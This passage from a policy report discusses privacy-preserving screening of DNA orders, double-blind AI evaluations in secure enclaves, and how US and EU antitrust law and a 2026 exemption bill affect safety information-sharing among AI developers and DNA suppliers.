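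Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* says the joint training took less than ten weeks. Engineers first had to adapt OpenFold3 to run across five separate corporate computer systems, and Apheris acknowledges that this created problems with memory, communication and timing.

By September 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson had joined another project on how small molecules bind to proteins. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes two more schemes. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models if they let it train those models on their data, and five companies are testing federated learning for antibodies and other biological drugs. AI developers could plausibly use federated learning to train a shared misuse detector without giving one another their customers' conversations.

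### Checking a DNA order without reading it

A DNA supplier that uses an outside screening service may have to show that service what its customers are ordering. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, avoids this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA cuts each order into stretches as short as 30 DNA letters and looks for exact matches with stretches from known hazards and their predicted variants. Esvelt, who criticised the American policy of November 2026 for setting its minimum at 50 letters, helped to design SecureDNA.

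Like the orders, the hazard list has to stay hidden, because an attacker who knew which variants were on it could order one that wasn't.

An ordinary one-way function gives only weak protection. It turns a piece of DNA into a number by a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. An attacker who stole the list of numbers could still apply the function to every stretch of every published genome and see which results matched.

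SecureDNA therefore compares H(x)ᵏ, which is H(x) raised to the power of a secret key, k. The supplier obtains this number without learning the key, and the server that holds the key never learns x:

1. **Blind the input.** The supplier calculates H(x), picks a random number r, and sends H(x)ʳ to the key server.
2. **Apply the key.** The key server raises this to the power k and returns H(x)ʳᵏ.
3. **Unblind.** The supplier raises the reply to the power 1/r, which cancels r and leaves H(x)ᵏ.
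4. **Compare.** The supplier sends H(x)ᵏ to a database that holds H(d)ᵏ for every hazard d. The database reports whether the number is there.

In a toy example that uses only remainders after division by 23, H(x) is 4, the key is 3 and the supplier picks 5 as its random number.

- The supplier calculates 4⁵ = 1,024 and sends the remainder, 12.
- The key server calculates 12³ = 1,728 and returns the remainder, 3.
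- The supplier calculates 3⁹ = 19,683 and gets a remainder of 18.

Raising 4 directly to the power of the key gives the same answer, because 4³ = 64 also leaves a remainder of 18. The power 9 undoes the power 5 in this small system because 5 × 9 = 45 is one more than a multiple of 11, and 4¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1. The key server received only the number 12, which a different piece of DNA combined with a different random number could also have produced. The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to work backwards by trial and error.

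### Why several servers hold the key

SecureDNA splits the key among several servers to avoid two problems. Anyone with the whole key could run through the possible pieces of DNA and uncover both the orders and the hazard list. If only one server held the key, every supplier that depended on it would have to stop screening whenever it went offline.

In the toy example, the key, 3, could be split between two servers, with one holding 1 and the other holding 2, so that neither has the whole key. When the supplier sends 12, the first server returns 12¹ = 12. The second calculates 12² = 144 and returns the remainder, 6. The supplier multiplies the two replies to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 3, the same number a single key server would have sent.

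This simple split fails if either server is offline. SecureDNA instead uses Shamir's secret sharing, which works as long as a chosen minimum number of servers are online. With five servers and a minimum of three, any two can be offline. A thief would need to break into three servers before the operators next replaced the shares.

### What SecureDNA gives away

The supplier learns whether an order matched a hazard, as intended. The database's operator learns roughly how long the order was and, after a match, which scrambled entry it matched. The operator may also notice when two suppliers submit the same stretch of DNA. This is a leak, but records of partial matches from several suppliers might help catch split orders.

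The system depends on suppliers wanting to avoid hazards, since a supplier can ignore a match or leave the system. Users also have to trust the people who compile the list and the foundation that issues the software and certificates. Security also requires that no single attacker control too many key servers.

A dishonest user could try to discover the list by submitting guesses as orders, so SecureDNA limits the number of queries. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in these limits. The servers could not reliably identify which supplier was contacting them, so a corrupted server could have posed as an honest supplier and used up that supplier's allowance. Sherman and colleagues considered the risk low, and version 1.1.0 fixes the problem.

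Their study is a useful independent check, partly because it did not need to break the cryptography to find a fault in how the computers identified one another. The SecureDNA team said its main defence against such attacks was monitoring for unusual behaviour, but it had not made the monitoring software public. The team also considered the secrecy of the list less important than Sherman and colleagues did, because public documents already describe most known hazards.

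The running costs look low. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware could handle all the DNA made worldwide for five years, and that a very large supplier would need three $2,000 computers. These figures exclude the staff who keep the list up to date. In the designers' own test on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, more than 99% of sequences passed, and every sequence the system refused was closely related to a hazard. The designers accept that AI-designed proteins will gradually make the system less effective, because it can catch only variants that someone has predicted.

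### Finding the people on both lists

The same arithmetic could help an AI developer and a DNA supplier find out, without a key server, whether anyone appears on both the developer's list of banned users and the supplier's list of refused customers. The developer chooses a secret power, a, and the supplier chooses another, b. The method works because the powers can be applied in either order, so H(x)ᵃ raised to the power b equals H(x)ᵇ raised to the power a.

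1. The developer calculates H(x)ᵃ for the email address of each banned user and sends the results to the supplier.
2. The supplier raises each result to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends H(y)ᵇ for each customer it has refused, in shuffled order.
3. The developer raises the supplier's numbers to the power a. If a number now appears in both sets, that person is on both lists.

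Suppose that H turns one person's address into 4, a is 3 and b is 5, and that the companies again use remainders after division by 23. The developer sends 18, which the supplier turns into 3. The supplier sends 12 for the same person, which the developer also turns into 3. Because the results match, the developer knows that this banned user tried to buy DNA, and it can tell the supplier. The two companies learn nothing about anyone else except how many names the other submitted.

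This could connect a banned account with an odd DNA order without either company showing the other its records. But it would miss an attacker who gave each company a different email address, because changing even one character produces an unrelated number. Delivery addresses or payment details might work better, but only if both companies wrote them in exactly the same form.

Dishonest lists are a more serious problem. If two suppliers compared their full customer lists, one could add the name of every biotechnology start-up it knew and discover which of them bought from its rival. The mathematics can't be used to check whether a name belongs on a list. Limiting the comparison to refused customers and capping the length of each list would reduce the temptation to cheat, and an outside auditor could check a sample of entries.

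The computing costs very little. Most of the work would be agreeing on who belongs on a list and what happens after a match.

### Running a private test on a private model

These methods suit sums and simple comparisons. Oldenhof and colleagues consider heavier kinds of encrypted computation less practical for large amounts of data because they need so much extra computing. In a secure enclave, the chip instead decrypts the data and does ordinary calculations on it, while preventing the machine's owner from seeing the data.

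This is useful for testing AI models because testers and developers both have information to protect. A tester who sends questions through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, and the questions might accidentally end up in training data. The developer could instead give the tester a copy of the model, but would then risk losing control of an extremely valuable asset. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect testers' secrets especially poorly.

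*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave can protect both. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise that chip's signature. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine would find only scrambled data if it inspected that memory.

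The tester and the developer also need to know what the enclave will do with their secrets. Remote attestation gives them a signed report of which software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters that layer. The chip signs these fingerprints together with a new random number supplied by whoever requested the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to, and uploads its secrets only if they all match.

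A valid report does not prove that the software is safe. If the agreed program contained a hidden instruction to send the test questions to the developer, its fingerprint would still match. Someone has to read the published source code, then rebuild the program from it to confirm that the fingerprint is the same. But the code that runs a commercial model is secret, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send anything out.

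### What the pilots achieved

In 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) took part in a rehearsal that used no real secrets, only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that setting up and approving the test took 28 minutes even with everyone on the same call, and that computation took only 71 seconds of that.

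The British Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (October 2025) describes a pilot that used an enclave to combine statistics from two sites. Neither side could see the other's raw numbers. The system also hid any combined result below five and added random noise to each result. Adding noise in this way is called differential privacy, and it limits how much a published figure can reveal about one person. At the setting the pilot used, a simple count would typically be off by about one. Hiding a whole company's contribution would take much more noise. In the earlier example, concealing whether developer C had contributed its 20 bans would take about 20 times as much, which would obscure the total of 37.

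In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a research institute that works on checking AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second set of questions on harmful content relevant to Singapore. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the test.

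This was a real improvement on 2024, but testers still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its systems signed and checked the attestation report. Some of the code that ran Gemini remained secret and had not gone through the approved-operations check, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild an identical copy of the operating system. The pilot therefore protected testers' questions well against accidental leaks, but much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them.

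Even a better-designed enclave would depend on the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's secret keys leaked, someone could forge attestation reports. Researchers have also broken into earlier secure hardware, for example by measuring tiny differences in its behaviour. The Google pilot needed only one graphics chip, but the largest models need many linked chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about a model's design.

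The model's answers also leak information, and encryption can't prevent this. AVERI's staff read Gemini's answers to grade them. The two sides could agree to release only an overall score, but the tester would then have trouble noticing a grading error.

Trask and colleagues report less than 5% extra computing. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort, and every new pair of organisations will have to repeat at least some of that work until there are standard procedures. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on private testing and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

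An enclave alone would not have prevented the breaches of 2026. It stops the machine's owner from looking in, but a model inside can still get out through an open internet connection. Attestation might have helped Irregular's customers discover the faulty setup before their tests began, but only if it covered the software meant to block internet access.

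## What antitrust law allows: from the 1969 smog case to AI safety

Encryption can limit what competitors learn about one another, but an agreement between them can still break antitrust law. Antitrust authorities are suspicious of such agreements because companies that cooperate for a good reason sometimes use the cooperation to avoid competing, on safety as well as price. The US Justice Department accused American carmakers of this in 1969, and European carmakers admitted to something similar in 2021.

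### Two cases about cleaner cars

Car exhaust caused about 60% of American air pollution in the 1960s, and the federal government encouraged carmakers to develop pollution controls together. According to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the Justice Department then sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming they had worked together to delay the controls instead.

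One example was General Motors' "blow-by" connection, which fed unburned gasoline back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models. The Justice Department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely said they could not fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models, and that the carmakers introduced them only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

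Such an agreement would have made commercial sense, because regulators and customers might have asked why the other companies could not fit a device if one had done so early. With a common date, no company would have faced that question.

No court decided whether the carmakers had done this, so the case is weak evidence that their safety programme went wrong, though it illustrates well how one could. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970), a grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the two sides settled the later civil suit after eight months of negotiation. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work the government wanted.

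The settlement originally barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these limits to allow lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators, but the companies still could not agree to delay installing a device or agree not to file their own statements.

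Those later terms would suit AI developers fairly well. Developers could study a danger together, but each would decide for itself when to introduce a safeguard and would remain free to tell a regulator that the others were wrong.

The European case had a clearer result, an €875 million fine on BMW and Volkswagen. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and a larger tank lets a car clean more exhaust between refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and exchanged commercially sensitive information, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021). Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, called it a case of "how legitimate cooperation went wrong".

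The European Commission found that the companies could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All of them acknowledged their involvement, according to the Commission's statement, which CleanTechnica reprinted in *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

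AI developers could make the same mistake with a joint safety test. If each promised not to require or advertise anything stricter than the test, a developer with better safeguards would have little commercial reason to use them.

### What section 1 and Article 101 forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not prevent a developer from delaying its own model because of a worrying test result, since that involves no agreement with a competitor. It might forbid two developers from promising each other to delay their models.

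Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal automatically, or "per se". A court won't consider whether the fixed price was fair or whether the companies meant well.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the challenger to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond that it also helps competition, for example by producing something better or cheaper. The challenger can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

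A benefit to public safety does not necessarily count as a benefit to competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concludes that public safety is generally a weak justification for restraining competition, even under the rule of reason.

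Private parties who win an antitrust case can normally recover three times their losses, so an illegal agreement that cost customers $10 million could cost its members $30 million plus legal fees.

Article 101 of the EU treaty similarly forbids agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement can escape the ban if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
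- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains only the restrictions needed to achieve that benefit.
- It leaves substantial competition in place.

European law treats some joint research favorably. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), quotes an EU regulation under which joint research is expected to bring the most progress when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. But the European Commission can act against companies just for exchanging information, without having to prove a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would have to comply with both US and EU law.

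### When competitors may exchange information

Competitors may exchange some information. Courts consider whether an exchange would make it easier for the companies to stop competing, and the type of information matters a great deal. For example, a company can learn something about a rival's prices next month from a discount offered to a named customer, but not from a suspicious internet address.

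The age and detail of the information matter too. A rival can do less with last year's industry average than with one company's current figures or future plans. Finally, an exchange is more dangerous in a concentrated market, because three large sellers can watch and respond to one another more easily than fifty small ones can.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee argued that oil companies' exchange of information about what they paid certain staff had held down wages. A federal appeals court let the case continue after considering how current and specific the information was and whether the public could see it.

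American agencies once advised hospitals and other health care providers that an exchange of price or wage data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each published figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Three AI developers would have failed the test anyway, because three are too few to hide any one company's figures.

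Sending information through software does not solve the antitrust problem. According to Mayer Brown, two federal appeals courts in recent cases about pricing algorithms focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A screening service that compares DNA suppliers' orders to find split orders has a very different purpose, but it would face the same objection if it also used those orders to advise suppliers on prices.

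### The protections companies already have

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement in April 2014 assuring companies that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The statement covered technical information, such as the traces of an attack and ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the same reasoning may not extend to agreements about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. The statement also does not bind state officials or customers who want to sue.

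Congress provided firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate federal antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or help one another deal with cybersecurity threats. But the Act does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

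The Act was still in force in early December 2026. Its recent history explains why companies hesitate to rely on it.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| Several days after 30 January 2026 | Lapsed |
| From then until 11 December 2026 | In force under two more extensions |

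Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) describes the lapses. President Trump signed the latest extension on 3 September as part of a temporary spending law, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

Congress had not decided whether to extend the Act beyond 11 December. The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate's would not. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that Senator Rand Paul wanted new limits on the agency CISA before he would support a long renewal. In early December, negotiators were discussing another temporary spending law, to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks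 Continue* (2026). Earlier temporary spending laws had extended the Act, so this one might too.

An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to actual losses, which in the earlier example would reduce the maximum from $30 million to $10 million. A joint biology trial or a shared set of safety tests could plausibly qualify.

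However, Felstead points out that this law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint promise to pause development. It also suits planned projects better than urgent warnings, because a researcher who discovers a new jailbreak may want to call a competitor before anyone has written a contract or notified the government.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has revived the practice. A letter might work well for a permanent exchange of jailbreaks, because one letter could cover hundreds of warnings. But reviews often take months, and a favourable letter does not prevent private lawsuits.

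For more general advice, companies used to consult the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. These included a safety zone for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market. A collaboration among the largest AI developers would probably have exceeded that share, but the guidelines would still have helped their lawyers predict how officials would analyse a plan.

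The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace them. RAND and several other organisations asked for guidance on AI security.

Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries. They wanted courts to keep examining the facts of each agreement. Case-by-case review would preserve flexibility but would not give a cautious lawyer the quick answer that AI developers want.

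In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating the guidelines. By October, the Justice Department was considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

### Testing an arrangement of five companies

In a hypothetical example, three AI developers and two DNA suppliers want to pool six kinds of information. Together, the developers sell most of the advanced AI models, and the suppliers sell most of the synthetic genes in their country. The table roughly estimates the antitrust risk of each item under American law. A court could disagree, particularly if the companies' emails revealed a commercial motive.

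| Item | Likely risk | Safer approach |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses | Low | Share technical details and let each company decide when to fix them |
| Banned accounts | Low to moderate | Share the evidence and let each company decide whether to ban |
| Refused customers | Moderate | Share only refusals made for safety reasons |
| Results on unreleased models | Moderate to high | Give rivals a specific warning instead of full results |
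| Release dates | High | Leave them out |
| Common thresholds for release | Low if voluntary, high if binding | Publish a minimum standard that anyone can exceed |

Known weaknesses are the easiest information to share under antitrust law. The 2015 Act probably covers a technique for taking over an AI agent inside a company's network. It is less likely to cover a jailbreak that produces advice about a toxin, or a way to disguise a toxin gene so that it passes screening. Sharing these would still carry little antitrust risk, because the details would help competitors improve their defences without revealing much about prices or plans.

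The companies might also agree to keep a weakness secret until all of them had fixed it. A delay of a few weeks could be justified, since an early announcement would help attackers. Courts sometimes allow such a restriction if it is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. But if one supplier had a repair ready and the other asked it to wait six months to avoid embarrassment, the agreement would look much more like the alleged delay of the blow-by device.

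When developers share information about banned accounts, the main antitrust risk is a boycott. One developer can tell the others that an account used stolen payment cards and asked repeatedly about a toxin, and each can then decide for itself what to do. If they all agreed in advance to ban anyone on a shared list, they could shut out an innocent customer or a start-up that was training a competing model. The evidence they share should include only what the others need to recognise the threat, not details such as how much the customer spent.

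The suppliers have to take similar care when sharing information about customers they have refused. Reporting that a laboratory gave a false address serves safety, but reporting that it paid late does not. Passing such information through one of the AI developers would not remove the antitrust risk, because a court could treat the developer as a go-between for an agreement between the suppliers.

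Results on unreleased models are harder to share safely. In a group of three, removing the developer's name would do little to hide whose result it was, because each company knows its own result and has only two others to guess between. A developer could instead warn that a new model had become good at correcting failed virus experiments, and suggest how to test for this. The warning would still reveal something about the model, but much less than a full set of scores.

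The developers don't need one another's release dates to do this. A DNA supplier might have a better reason to know that a model with new biological abilities was coming in March, since it could strengthen its screening beforehand. The developer could tell the supplier privately, because the two companies do not compete, but the supplier would have to keep the date from the other developers.

Release thresholds are the most difficult item because they could do the most good. Suppose the three developers agreed not to release any model that doubled a novice's chance of producing a virus. Felstead thinks that a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output. Customers would get fewer new models, and none of the developers would lose ground to the others by waiting.

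A public standard that each developer chose to adopt would be much easier to defend under antitrust law. Each developer would run the test, judge its own result and remain free to set a stricter limit. The standard would also be weaker, because a developer that failed the test could still release its model. This is the main drawback of complying with current law, and careful drafting would not remove it.

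### What the law means for Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, so they could improve their defences. Anthropic did not release this preview to the general public.

Antitrust law gives a company considerable freedom to choose its customers, so Anthropic's decision to limit access was probably lawful on its own. Courts would normally judge its contracts with the partners under the rule of reason, as they do other agreements between a supplier and its customers. If the partners used Mythos to find weaknesses in software and warned one another about them, that would also be close to the main kind of activity that the 2014 statement and the 2015 Act protect.

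The programme could still cause problems in some cases. A large technology company may both buy Anthropic's models and compete with them, and as a partner, it would learn what Mythos could do before other rivals did. Anthropic could reduce this risk by limiting what the partner's own model developers could see.

A security company outside the programme might complain that it could lose customers to competitors whose staff were no better, because they could use Mythos to find weaknesses and it could not. Restricting access in this way would not necessarily break antitrust law, which protects competition rather than individual competitors. But Anthropic could answer the complaint more easily if it chose partners by published criteria, such as how many people depend on their software, and admitted others as the danger fell.

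The argument for limiting access is that a wider release would have helped attackers as well as defenders. Just Security adds that it would have given Chinese developers more opportunity to copy Mythos's abilities through distillation. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway, and a White House official has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot distilled Fable, an Anthropic model more restricted than Mythos. Still, even a few months' delay could let defenders repair a good deal of software.

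The legal position would change if several developers limited access together. Chinese developers need only one good American model to copy, so a Just Security article argues that limited releases would work better if companies with similar models coordinated them. The article acknowledges that a court might consider this automatically illegal. Competition is supposed to let customers turn to a second developer when the first refuses them, and coordination would remove that choice.

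OpenAI also first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Two developers can lawfully reach the same decision separately. But if they agreed with each other on how long to wait before a wider release, the government's request might not protect them. The federal government had encouraged the carmakers to cooperate, and the Justice Department still sued them.

### Does the law deter companies, or only caution?

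Developers say antitrust law deters them. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security reports that employees at leading developers often give similar explanations in private, citing their companies' lawyers.

These accounts deserve some scepticism. The article's writers helped to develop the exemption bill now before Congress, and the Forum's members would benefit from it. A company might also blame antitrust law to avoid admitting that it doesn't want to help a rival. Current and former antitrust officials have generally doubted that safety work needs an exemption, according to Mondaq.

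In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that developers' lawyers would prevent almost any significant cooperation between ordinary employees unless the government offered guidance or a safe harbour. The government offered neither, yet in 2025 the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The prediction was too pessimistic, though both efforts had limits consistent with legal caution.

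The lapses of the 2015 Act provide a rough test of whether legal protection affects sharing, because companies temporarily lost that protection while the threats continued. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health industry's ISAC, said the autumn 2025 lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. But Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said in Alger (2026), *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, that some organisations had stopped sharing entirely until the protection returned.

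Both could be right. Members of an established group already have procedures and trust one another, so they may keep sharing information after a law expires. A company that shares less often may leave the decision to a lawyer, who has little to gain by saying yes. AI developers and DNA suppliers have no comparable history of sharing with each other, so they are probably closer to the second case.

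Caution seems to be a bigger obstacle than the law to sharing jailbreaks and technical traces of attacks, so clear official guidance might help a lot without changing what is legal. But lawyers would be right to warn against binding agreements to delay or limit releases, and guidance from federal agencies could not stop a customer or a state from suing over them.

Developers could find out how much caution about antitrust law limits sharing by asking the Justice Department to review a narrow plan for sharing jailbreaks. If the department approved the plan and the companies still shared very little, antitrust law would no longer be a convincing explanation.

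## The 2026 bill to exempt AI threat sharing from antitrust law

An act of Congress could protect AI developers from private lawsuits, which federal guidance cannot do. On 23 July 2026, one Democrat and one Republican in each chamber introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would exempt some joint work on AI dangers from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks sponsored S. 5105, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored H.R. 9914.

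The bill follows the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, but it would also let competitors agree to delay or limit their models. This is much more contentious than letting them share information, and people debating the bill in Washington since September have often confused the two.

### Who may share, and about which risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* protects any two or more "non-Federal entities". This term comes from the 2015 law and includes private companies, non-profits, and state and local governments. These entities do not have to be large or develop AI. They may exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff.

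Whatever they exchange must relate to the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

1. let China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steal, copy, develop or use AI in a way that significantly threatens American national security
2. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
3. seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water
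4. substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
5. improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above
6. be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The companies must also be trying to identify, test, investigate, prevent or reduce the risk, or do something similar. The bill's official title mentions "frontier model risks", but its rules apply to AI in general. They would therefore cover a specialised protein-design model, although its maker could not join the Frontier Model Forum.

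The list covers only some cases of distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. The first risk applies to copying by one of the four countries or by a company it owns, controls or directs. A private Chinese developer acting for commercial reasons might not fit that description. The sixth risk could still apply if, for example, the copied model would help people make weapons. But if a harmless start-up trained a customer-service model on a rival's answers, developers could not rely on the bill to share the start-up's name.

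### The conditions

Companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, so any other purpose can play only an insubstantial part. This could be a problem for developers that share information about distillation, because stopping others from copying their models protects profits as well as safety. If a banned reseller sued and found emails about lost revenue, the developers would have to persuade a court that protecting revenue was only an insubstantial part of their purpose.

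The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company has to prove that it more likely than not qualifies. A customer or competitor could still sue, and a small developer might fear the legal fees nearly as much as the damages.

A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it might let its safety staff, but not its product planners, read a rival's test results.

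The bill's permission to share does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 law also excludes customer lists and future competitive plans, but the bill mentions neither. The omission is probably sensible, since a list of banned accounts is a kind of customer list, and a warning about an unreleased model reveals something about future plans. But it also leaves employees without a clear rule for recognising when a conversation has gone too far.

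Companies could share information without notifying the government, but before agreeing on a delay, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need permission or have to wait for a reply. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn that several developers had agreed to hold back a product.

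The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose. The court could also stop one that was reasonably likely to increase AI risks overall, even if the companies meant well. For example, a joint delay might increase those risks if it kept a better defensive tool from hospitals while attackers used foreign models.

The bill has no expiry date. Companies would avoid the kind of lapses the 2015 law has had, but Congress would have no fixed date for reviewing whether they had misused the exemption.

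The bill uses the 2015 law's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws only to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones. Companies might therefore still be liable under a stricter state law. The bill does not protect them from other kinds of claims, so a customer whom a supplier wrongly called dangerous could still sue for defamation.

### DNA suppliers, drug companies and joint tests

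A DNA supplier or drug company could use the exemption, but only for dangers connected with AI. The table shows how the bill would probably apply to some invented cases and some that resemble real ones.

| Arrangement | Would the bill protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI developer warns a DNA supplier about a user who asked how to make a toxin weapon | Probably | The warning concerns AI's potential to help make a weapon |
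| DNA suppliers compare AI-redesigned toxins that their screening software missed | Probably | AI could help an attacker get past screening |
| DNA suppliers share the name of a customer with a false address | Probably not, without a link to AI | The danger may have nothing to do with AI |
| A drug company warns others that its design model can produce nerve agents | Probably | The bill covers specialised models |
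| Drug companies train a joint model to find better medicines | No | They are not trying to reduce a listed risk |
| AI developers test one another's models for help with cyberattacks | Probably | Testing is a permitted purpose |
| AI developers compare how much their models flatter users | Probably not | Flattery is not a listed risk |

Suppliers would often struggle to show the link to AI. A supplier may know that a customer's laboratory does not exist, but not whether the customer used a chatbot. It could argue that anyone planning such an order might have had help from AI, but a court could find this too speculative. The supplier would bear the burden of proof. The bill would probably not cover most comparisons of ordinary orders, including those meant to find split orders.

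The link to AI is much clearer when an AI developer takes part in the sharing. If a developer bans someone for asking about a toxin and a DNA supplier has refused an order from the same person, both facts help show how AI could contribute to a weapon. The bill would therefore do more to protect sharing between AI developers and DNA suppliers than sharing among DNA suppliers alone.

The bill appears to cover joint testing as well as information exchange. Its permitted purposes include evaluation and testing, and its definition of assistance would let one developer lend another its staff, test software or computers. Several developers could also build a shared sandbox for biology or cyber tests. The exemption would cover only part of an exercise like the one OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025, because that exercise also measured flattery and factual errors.

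If the developers agreed to keep any model that fails the shared test off the market, they would also be agreeing on a limit and would have to notify the Justice Department first.

### Whether Congress has passed it

Neither bill appears to have advanced on its own. In late July, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed one Republican co-sponsor for the Senate version. The tracker's entry for the House version listed five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. Neither entry showed any action after introduction.

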